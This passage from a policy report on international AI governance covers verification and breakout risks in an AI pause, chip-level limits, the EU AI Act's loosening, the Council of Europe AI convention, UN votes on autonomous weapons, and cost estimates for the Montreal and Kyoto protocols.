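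Most arms treaties also allow a state to leave early if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. North Korea used one in 2003 to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many remaining members still do not recognise its departure. In an AI pause, an announced exit would be less dangerous than a secret one because the other side could restart at once, and the four months' notice that Finke recommends would give it time to prepare.

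If the deal collapsed, the race that followed would still be worse than if nobody had paused. Forethought estimates that compute in Plan A grows about a hundredfold by 2033. If the collapse came then, runaway AI self-improvement would go about 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal, so a year's progress would take about two weeks.

### Limits built into chips

Inspectors can discover a breach only after it has begun, but a limit built into the chips could prevent it or at least slow it down. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. The processor could report what the chip had been used for, or it could block jobs that the agreement forbids. A cheating state would then have to defeat the mechanism on many chips or collect enough chips without it. In Gan's example, each extra month this took would keep the pause worthwhile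 for about four months longer.

Such limits would need inspectors too. Chips made before the agreement would lack the processor, and a state could manufacture new ones without it. A rival might also have hidden a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own version of the processor and that a chip would lock unless the two versions agreed. Inspectors would have to watch the factories and take samples. If they examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. Limits in chips could therefore hold better than inspection alone, but only if inspection already worked, and the technology may take several years to develop.

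Plan A goes further by requiring American and Chinese chips to receive regular coded messages from the other country to keep running. Each country would also put its new data centres where its rival could easily seize or destroy them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If one side cheated, both would lose their computing power.

Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated and China retaliated, China would lose its own data centres, while the United States might already have copied its best models elsewhere. To stop a quick recovery, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Like Gan's frightened leader, China might decide that retaliating would hurt it more than the breach.

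A simpler remedy would be to stop making AI chips during the pause. *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty discusses halting production or destroying existing chips, which would lengthen the time a state needed to break out. In Gan's model, the follower would then need at least 12 months to catch up no matter how long the pause lasted, and the cost of deterring it would stop rising. Forethought also leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, although software leaks to secret projects more easily. But halting production would take income from the chipmakers and exporting countries that now profit most from the AI boom, whereas Plan A would let them keep growing.

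## Europe's binding rules and their loosening

The European Union has accepted binding law on how companies may develop and sell AI, which Washington and Beijing have avoided. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. Regulators can fine companies that break it, so the EU has the outside enforcer that a treaty between great powers would lack. The EU is also the only party so far to the Council of Europe's convention on AI. But American and Chinese companies must follow the Act only when they offer AI in Europe, so European governments still worry about falling behind. Since 2023 that worry has affected what the rules cover and when they apply.

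### The dispute over foundation models

In 2021 the European Commission proposed regulating AI by use, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. The European Parliament later wanted to add duties for foundation models, the large models that other companies build products on. By autumn 2023 Parliament and the member states were negotiating the final text.

The talks nearly failed in November. Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from national AI companies, turned against binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting two hours early (Taylor Wessing, *AI Act at risk*, 2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said that when he left the room, he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

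On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct for foundation models instead of legal rules (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). Under their proposal, companies that broke the code would initially have faced no sanctions (Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023).

The governments had two companies in mind, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Both had argued against regulating foundation models, according to TIME, and feared a disadvantage against American and Chinese rivals that already had more computing power, money, data and staff. Mistral was seven months old, and Aleph Alpha had announced more than $500 million in funding that month.

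France and Germany changed their position once each had a company that might reach the frontier. Each then had more to lose from binding rules, just as an ambitious country would from a treaty that ruled out a frontier industry. This does not explain Italy's position, because Italy had no comparable company.

The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, as the three governments wanted, but the code is backed by legal duties and fines.

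Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha swayed the outcome through privileged access to the French and German governments. It quotes an industry assessment that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". If so, the Act burdened these companies much less than they had feared, perhaps because their lobbying had worked. Two months after the compromise, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as Europe's independent champion.

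Even the EU's original proposals would not have stopped anyone from training a larger model. The draft treaty against superintelligence would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas the EU adds paperwork and testing at 10²⁵ FLOP. European governments therefore fought over competitiveness even though the rules would have burdened developers far less than a cap.

### From the Draghi report to the omnibus

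In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, delivered a report on competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He found that the gap between American and EU output had grown from about 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023, mainly because of the EU's weak productivity, especially in technology. He called for an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year. He also counted around 100 laws affecting technology companies and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and warned that overlapping rules on data and AI could hold back European developers.

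The first proposal the Commission dropped was a directive on liability for AI. Proposed in 2022, it would have helped people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims will still have some remedy under a revised law on defective products, which covers software and applies from 9 December 2026.

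Delaying the AI Act took longer. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in its main obligations, but the Commission refused. In September Draghi proposed pausing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood, and on 18 November France and Germany called for a one-year delay. The Commission proposed its "digital omnibus" the next day.

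The Council, which represents the member states, gave the regulation final approval on 29 June 2026 (Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). It is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start.

Table 14. When the AI Act's main rules apply

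| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new prohibitions from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

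Some delay would have made sense even to a government unconcerned about competitiveness, because the official technical standards were not ready. Following these standards is the easiest way for companies to prove that a high-risk system complies, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, and the rest are still in development (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025)). If the remaining standards are late too, companies will have a reason to ask for another delay.

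The omnibus weakened the Act in some respects but also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, which is part of the Commission (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS stresses that the risk-based approach remains and that the changes mostly concern deadlines and supervision (*Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo agrees that the substance remains but is disappointed by it. She calls the changes more cosmetic than real because the demands on high-risk systems, which she considers excessive, will still take effect.

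The EU kept the duties most relevant to frontier AI unchanged. They apply to only a few developers, most of them American, while the postponed rules would have applied to many European manufacturers, banks and employers.

### A treaty with a choice about companies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, began negotiating its AI convention in 2022. The convention requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. They must assess risks, provide remedies for people whose rights are violated through the use of AI, and consider whether to ban particular uses. They must also report on what they have done, but the treaty has no inspectors or fines.

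The Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) applies fully to AI used by public authorities and by companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state must "address risks and impacts" but may choose between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The state must declare its choice and can change it at any time.

The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and Britain, wanted the treaty to exclude private companies unless a state opted in, while the EU wanted it to include them unless a state opted out. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reported in early 2024 that Israel had joined the American side and that the group had threatened not to sign if the treaty covered companies.

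The American motive was partly legal. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based on interviews with participants, found that Biden's negotiators did not want to get ahead of Congress, which had passed no general law on AI companies. The EU's position was easier to hold because its companies already faced the AI Act, so a treaty covering companies everywhere would have brought foreign competitors closer to the same rules.

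The EU and the United States swapped roles on national security. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, as long as it respects international law, and the treaty does not cover national defence at all. The EU insisted on the security exemption because its member states regard security as their own responsibility and had already removed it from the AI Act. Sovereignty therefore explains the EU's position better than competitiveness does. According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted national security included so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on their security services.

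The convention's most important exemption for frontier AI covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A laboratory could therefore train a far more capable model without coming under the treaty until it tested or released the model. Governments disagreed about how to treat companies and national security, but they agreed on exempting research. Civil society groups objected, but Hoxtell reports that officials broadly resisted prescriptive rules on research because they feared stifling innovation. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* reports that the Commission itself asked for the research exemption.

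The convention's 21 signatories include the United States, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Uruguay and the EU, which signed for all its members (Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026)). Britain signed on the first day, though it later refused to sign the Paris statement. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, three of them Council members. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under Trump.

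The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists declarations about companies from only three signatories. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged members to apply the convention to them in full.

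The EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act, so ratifying required almost nothing new of it. This helps to explain why it ratified first. Ten weeks later, the omnibus postponed a large part of the Act. The delay broke no obligation, because the convention is not in force and sets no deadlines for such rules, but it shows how a state can ratify a flexible treaty and adjust its burden afterwards.

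### What data protection cost

The AI Act is too new for anyone to have measured its economic effects. The best available evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which took effect in May 2018.

The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in EU and American technology companies between July 2017 and September 2018. They reported in a 2018 working paper that after GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%, both relative to the United States. Because these are relative changes, American growth unrelated to GDPR would also count as a European loss. American venture capital had an exceptionally good 2018, so the estimates may be too high. They also cover only the law's first four months, when investors were least certain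 how regulators would apply it.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Since nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, a drop in launches also reduces the number of successful apps. Their model implies that in the long run, app use and the benefit to consumers both fall by about a third. However, developers sell the same apps worldwide, so the study has no unaffected apps for comparison, and Google was also removing apps for its own reasons during these years.

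Two other studies suggest how the costs arise. Mert Demirer and colleagues found that two years after GDPR took effect, EU companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones and did 15% less computing. They estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente found that companies exposed to the law made 8% less profit and had 2% lower sales. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

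Together these studies are strong evidence that digital regulation has economic costs. They do not measure the value of privacy, so they cannot show that GDPR was a mistake. They may also be a poor guide to the AI Act, because almost every company handles personal data but few build high-risk AI. The findings on small companies probably apply best, because complying with the AI Act also involves large fixed costs.

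### What complying with the AI Act might cost

In 2021 the Commission estimated that bringing a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 into line with its proposal would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these would add 5% to 9% to the price.

That year, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the same think tank that called Krugman's view "flat wrong", estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. A business with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system.

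Most of the €400,000 is for a quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests products. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000. A medical device maker already has one. A start-up with a single product would have to cover the full cost from that product's sales, while a company with 50 high-risk products could spread it across them at less than €7,000 each. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that the cost was meant for companies with no procedures in place, and that the critics had applied it to the whole industry. They had also expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

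Even the critics' total comes to about €6 billion a year, or 0.03% of EU output, though neither 2021 estimate covers the duties for general-purpose models, which were added later. If Europe's gains from AI matched Acemoglu's low forecast for the United States, delaying them by one year would cost about €110 billion. The economic case against the Act therefore depends much less on paperwork than on whether the Act leads companies to postpone or abandon useful systems, which no study has yet measured.

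### Other explanations for Europe's lag

Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe's rules are not the main reason it has so few large technology companies. She points instead to a fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws combined with a fear of failure, and a poor record of attracting skilled immigrants.

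The timing supports her argument, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were all in business by 2004, long before GDPR. Figures on capital and markets support it too. According to Draghi's report, the EU accounts for 5% of the venture capital raised worldwide, compared with 52% for the United States and 40% for China. The IMF estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries have the same effect as a tariff of about 44% on goods and 110% on services. Mistral more likely turned to an American partner to find capital and customers than to escape the AI Act, whose main duties were not yet in force.

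Bradford's argument implies that deregulation would have a limited effect, but it does not contradict the GDPR studies. A law can measurably reduce investment and still explain only a small part of a gap that opened decades earlier. Her first cause, the fragmented European market, is partly a result of regulation, because national authorities apply different rules. A single EU law can reduce that fragmentation if all 27 countries enforce it the same way.

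The business scholar Michael Porter proposed in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make companies more competitive. In a 1995 article, he and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed rules draw attention to waste and push managers to find improvements that sometimes save more than compliance costs. Companies in the first country to regulate may also gain an early lead in products that others will need later. Critics replied that companies would not need a law to adopt profitable improvements.

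The evidence for Porter's stronger claim is thin. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that when American manufacturers' pollution-control costs rose by 10%, their research spending rose by about 1.5%, but with little sign of more patents. For data protection, Nicholas Martin and colleagues interviewed German start-ups and others in 2019 and found that GDPR both stimulated and constrained innovation. Some firms developed compliance products for other firms, and some abandoned ideas.

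Porter's hypothesis also has conditions that the AI Act has not met. Rules should leave companies free to choose their methods and should create as little uncertainty as possible. The EU postponed its deadline for high-risk AI systems less than a week before it was due to take effect. Companies that had prepared early had spent money that their competitors could now delay spending, which gives every company a reason to wait next time. An early lead in safety testing is also valuable only if other countries adopt similar rules. Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that they have not yet done so for AI.

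### How much was American pressure?

Chatham House attributes the EU's retreat to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth. It does not say how much each contributed, but the order of events and the choice of rules to loosen give some indication.

The loosening began before Trump returned to office. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules in 2023, and Draghi's report appeared two months before the 2024 American election. The Commission announced the end of the liability directive on the day that Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, too soon for the speech to have caused it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that month that the EU was cutting rules to become more competitive, not because of American pressure, though she would have had reason to say this even if American pressure had played a part.

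The United States did put pressure on the EU over its digital rules. The US government objected to the code of practice for general-purpose models in April 2025, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In November, shortly before the omnibus, the Financial Times quoted a senior EU official saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about changes to the AI Act and other digital rules.

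Pressure for the omnibus seems to have come mainly from within Europe. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, as European companies and the French and German governments had asked. It kept the duties on general-purpose models, which mostly bind American companies and would have been the obvious ones to relax if Washington had been the main force, and it gave the AI Office more power. Five days after the Commission published its proposal, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked in Brussels for looser digital rules in return for lower tariffs on steel and aluminium, so the proposal had evidently not satisfied Washington.

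Domestic economic worries therefore look like the main cause of the delay, with American pressure strengthening the case for it. The two are hard to separate fully, since fear of tariffs is itself an economic worry. American influence is much clearer in the convention's clause on companies, which the Biden administration obtained while trying to make the treaty one the United States could sign.

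## The negotiations on autonomous weapons

Most governments have never had to vote on a limit to AI development, but the UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The countries with the strongest armed forces are often the ones that resist rules, but several countries changed their votes even though their military capability had barely changed.

### What a treaty would cover

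Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a drone that searches an area and strikes any vehicle matching a stored profile is an autonomous weapon, but a drone whose pilot picks each target by remote control is not. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that the users of such weapons probably won't know who or what they will hit.

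Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross has proposed banning those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those designed to attack people. It would limit what types of target the others may attack, and where and for how long they may operate. A warship could therefore keep an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

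How much a state would give up under a ban depends largely on how the ban defines autonomous weapons. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which had to meet all of a set of criteria that included being impossible to switch off once launched and killing indiscriminately. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban and give up almost nothing.

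### One objection is enough

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of them objects. If each party had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would have only about a 28% chance of passing.

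According to Human Rights Watch (2024), a handful of major military powers have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block proposals to negotiate a binding treaty. In November 2023 the parties agreed only that a group of government experts should draft, by consensus, elements of an "instrument", and did not decide whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that this was far from negotiating an actual outcome.

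The consensus rule did not stop the CCW's parties from banning laser weapons designed to blind people in 1995, before any army had used them widely. But armies had other ways to disable soldiers. Autonomous drones are much harder to give up because they can keep attacking when an enemy jams the radio link to their pilots.

Supporters could also leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a week later by 154 votes to 3. A group of states negotiated the 1997 landmine ban outside the UN. More than 160 states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could set a standard that embarrasses states that don't join, but it would leave the most capable armed forces free to use the weapons.

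### The votes

The General Assembly adopts resolutions by majority vote, so a minority of opponents cannot block one, and their votes are recorded. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, and none has started treaty negotiations. The 2024 resolution set up a new UN discussion forum (Human Rights Watch, 2024), and 96 states attended its meeting in May 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports that the 2025 resolution asked the CCW's parties to finish drafting the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

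Table 15. General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons

| | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 166 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Ukraine, China, India, Fiji, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Nicaragua |
| December 2025 | 164 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

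The list of 2024 abstentions comes from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Each resolution first goes through the Assembly's disarmament committee, where support has been steady. The committee approved the 2024 text by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*), and the 2025 text by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In 2026, 163 states voted in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

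A vote for the resolutions is weak evidence that a country would accept a ban. Britain has supported them while arguing that no new treaty is needed. In September 2025, only 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Two months later, 156 states supported the resolution in committee.

### Do the strongest armies resist most?

Military spending is a rough measure of how much a country could gain from a new weapon. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute lists the ten biggest spenders in 2024 as the United States, China, Russia, Germany, India, Britain, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, France and Japan. Five of those ten voted against the 2024 resolution or abstained, compared with 13 (7%) of the UN's other 183 members. In 2025 the figures were four of the ten and 5% of the rest. The top spenders were therefore seven to eight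 times as likely as other countries to withhold support.

Countries that withheld support accounted for about 30% of world military spending in 2024 and about 60% in 2025, mainly because the United States changed its vote. The United States had a new president, whose officials were rejecting UN authority over AI in general. American forces' dependence on autonomous weapons had not grown enough over the year to explain the change.

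The 2024 abstentions also suggest that a threatening neighbour can matter as much as a large army. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania spend little on defence in absolute terms, but they border Russia, as do Poland and Ukraine. The three Baltic states and Poland later left the landmine treaty, citing the Russian threat. They were probably reluctant to rule out any weapon that could help a small army hold off a larger one. However, Finland has a much longer border with Russia and did not abstain on autonomous weapons. Of these countries, only Poland abstained in 2025.

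Regime type is a weaker guide to how states vote. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes nine of the 13 countries that voted against or abstained in 2025 as not free. Those nine are about 15% of all not-free countries, whereas about 5% of free countries withheld support. But the free countries that did so included the United States and Israel, whose armed forces are among the most advanced in the world, while most of the nine have little prospect of leading in military AI.

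Capability predicted opposition best in a different vote, in late 2025, when the Assembly demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine countries with nuclear weapons voted against (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), compared with three of the other 184 UN members. Yet the American, British and French governments had already promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they evidently objected to something else, perhaps to other countries telling them how to run their arsenals.

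### Rosendorf's study

Comparing votes with one characteristic at a time cannot separate the influence of capability from that of alliances, ideology or past commitments. Ondřej Rosendorf tried to separate these influences in *Predictors of Support for a Ban on Killer Robots* (2021), a statistical study of which states supported a preventive ban on autonomous weapons. He considered three kinds of motive: a state may expect little military benefit from the weapons, it may already be committed to humanitarian rules, or it may see supporting disarmament as part of its identity. Rosendorf concluded that all three influence a state's position, so military self-interest is only part of the explanation.

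The small number of supporters limits how much any such study can show. Only about 30 governments had called for a ban when he wrote, most of them in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Under a common rule of thumb in statistics, a study needs at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each predictor, which would allow only three predictors. Many characteristics are also correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, a country with a small defence budget is more likely to have joined other disarmament treaties.

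Declared support can also commit a state to little, or be short-lived. Campaigners listed China as a supporter because in 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. Argentina and Nicaragua had called for a ban but abstained in 2025. By then Argentina had elected Javier Milei, an ally of Trump. A study based on positions from before 2021 would have predicted the 2025 vote wrongly.

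### The A Coruña summit

Governments have been reluctant to endorse even voluntary rules. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 endorsed its declaration of 20 principles. The principles included keeping humans responsible for AI-powered weapons, testing systems thoroughly and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. Canada, Germany, France, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

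About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even though the text was not binding. Several delegates also said tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries wary of signing joint statements.

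The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits, but not tighter ones than their adversaries accepted. This fairly describes a binding ban that nobody can check. It explains less about a voluntary declaration, since a signatory could abandon the principles as soon as a rival did. Diplomatic tension and distrust of joint statements probably kept more countries from signing than fear of military disadvantage did.

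Ukraine's signature fits this reading. Ukraine was using drones with growing autonomy in a war for its survival, and it had abstained on the 2024 UN resolution, which could have led towards a treaty. A non-binding promise to test weapons and keep commanders responsible would not stop it from using any of those weapons.

### The November 2026 review conference

The expert group finished its work in early September 2026, when the 128 CCW parties reached consensus on a text (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The ICRC had already argued that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating binding rules. The parties were to decide at a review conference in Geneva that November.

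At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. But Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons.

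News reports differ on who was mainly responsible for the lack of a mandate. The summary of CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, while the summary of Arab News' report of the same title (2026) names only Russia. Under consensus, either country's objection would have been enough to block a mandate, so American support alone could not have produced one.

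The parties instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument, and will decide at the end whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But any party can still block a binding text in 2028, and armies will have bought many more autonomous weapons by then.

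The day before the conference ended, the US Treasury secretary announced the understanding with China that humans should be involved in military decisions. The United States was thus willing to make a vague promise to one rival while resisting negotiations with 127 other countries on a precise obligation.

### Arguments over a ban

Russia's main legal argument is that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Those rules make no exception for software. Supporters of a treaty reply that the rules assume a person can make these judgments about each attack. Suppose an officer launches a drone that will look for armoured vehicles over the next six hours. If it finds one beside a school bus, the officer cannot weigh the harm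 to the children because he or she does not know the bus is there. A new treaty could limit where and for how long the drone may search, which existing law leaves each state to decide.

Opponents of a ban also expect autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes. TechInformed quotes a Russian representative who argued that such weapons can outperform people and make errors less likely. This may be true for some tasks, since software does not panic or tire. But the number of mistakes also depends on the number of attacks. If human operators hit the wrong target in 10% of 100 strikes, they make 10 mistakes. If a machine has half their error rate but its low cost leads an army to carry out 1,000 strikes, it makes 50. An enemy can also learn to fool a program, which will then make the same mistake in every drone that runs it. Greater precision does not require full autonomy either, because software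 can help a human aim. The military case for removing the human rests more on speed and resistance to jamming.

The objection that states could cheat is harder to answer. Under a ban, the same drone could be legal while a human approves each strike and illegal after a software update lets it attack without approval, and the wreckage might not show which version was running. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armed forces keep sealed records of the human decision behind each attack and publish a short code calculated from each record. Investigators could ask for the record of a suspicious attack and use the code to check that nobody had altered it. This would help prove that a human approved a recorded strike, but an army could still leave a strike unrecorded.

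Supporters also point out that states comply with some bans without perfect inspection, because a weapon that few armies buy or train with is less tempting to use. That argument is weaker than it was a decade ago, because a ban would now require some countries to give up weapons they are using. The ICRC itself says that autonomous weapons are already here and spreading fast.

### Small economic stakes, clear military uses

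Talks on an autonomous weapons treaty have stalled, even though it would leave civilian AI almost untouched. If expected income were the main reason states resist binding rules on AI, they should resist this treaty least. In its 2026 budget, the US Defense Department asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, including many that carry no weapons. That is less than a tenth of the $170 billion that delaying AI's gains by a year would cost the United States on Acemoglu's low forecast. The budget figure measures spending, not the value of the weapons, but it shows how small the industry is next to the rest of the economy. Military competition and dislike of international constraints can therefore block a treaty even when little income is at stake.

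A limit on frontier AI would not necessarily fail for the same reasons. The military benefit of autonomous weapons is clear and immediate, whereas the benefit of winning a race to superintelligence is uncertain. The dangers also fall on different people. Suppose an autonomous weapon gives a country a military advantage worth 10, while its mistakes do 2 units of harm to that country and 20 to foreign civilians. A government that counts only harm to its own country will use the weapon. If all 22 fell on the country itself, as they might if it lost control of a very powerful AI system, the same government would hold back.

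Checking compliance could also be easier for frontier AI. Dozens of countries and some armed groups can build an attack drone from commercial parts, but training a frontier model takes a large data centre and chips that only a few companies can make. A useful agreement would need the United States and China above all, and no third country, including Russia, could veto a deal between them. But the two governments would have far more income to lose than they do in the Geneva talks.

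## Earlier treaties whose costs were calculated: Montreal, Kyoto and Washington

Governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva have no agreed estimate of what a ban would cost them. American officials had a cost estimate for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and economists produced several for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. The United States led the Montreal negotiations but never joined the Kyoto Protocol.

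### Two sets of numbers

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States, which used nearly half the world's CFCs, banned them from most spray cans in 1978. The Montreal Protocol went further by requiring rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998.

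Reagan's officials disagreed about how hard to push for such cuts, with the budget office sceptical and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in favour. The president's Council of Economic Advisers then found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even on industry's own estimates. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), reproduces the EPA's figures from a book by the economist Scott Barrett and compiles similar figures for Kyoto from a 2000 book by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

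Table 16. Estimated effects on the United States, in billions of dollars (1985 dollars for Montreal, 1990 dollars for Kyoto)

| | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with all parties | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, made by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto, with all parties | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts, made by the United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

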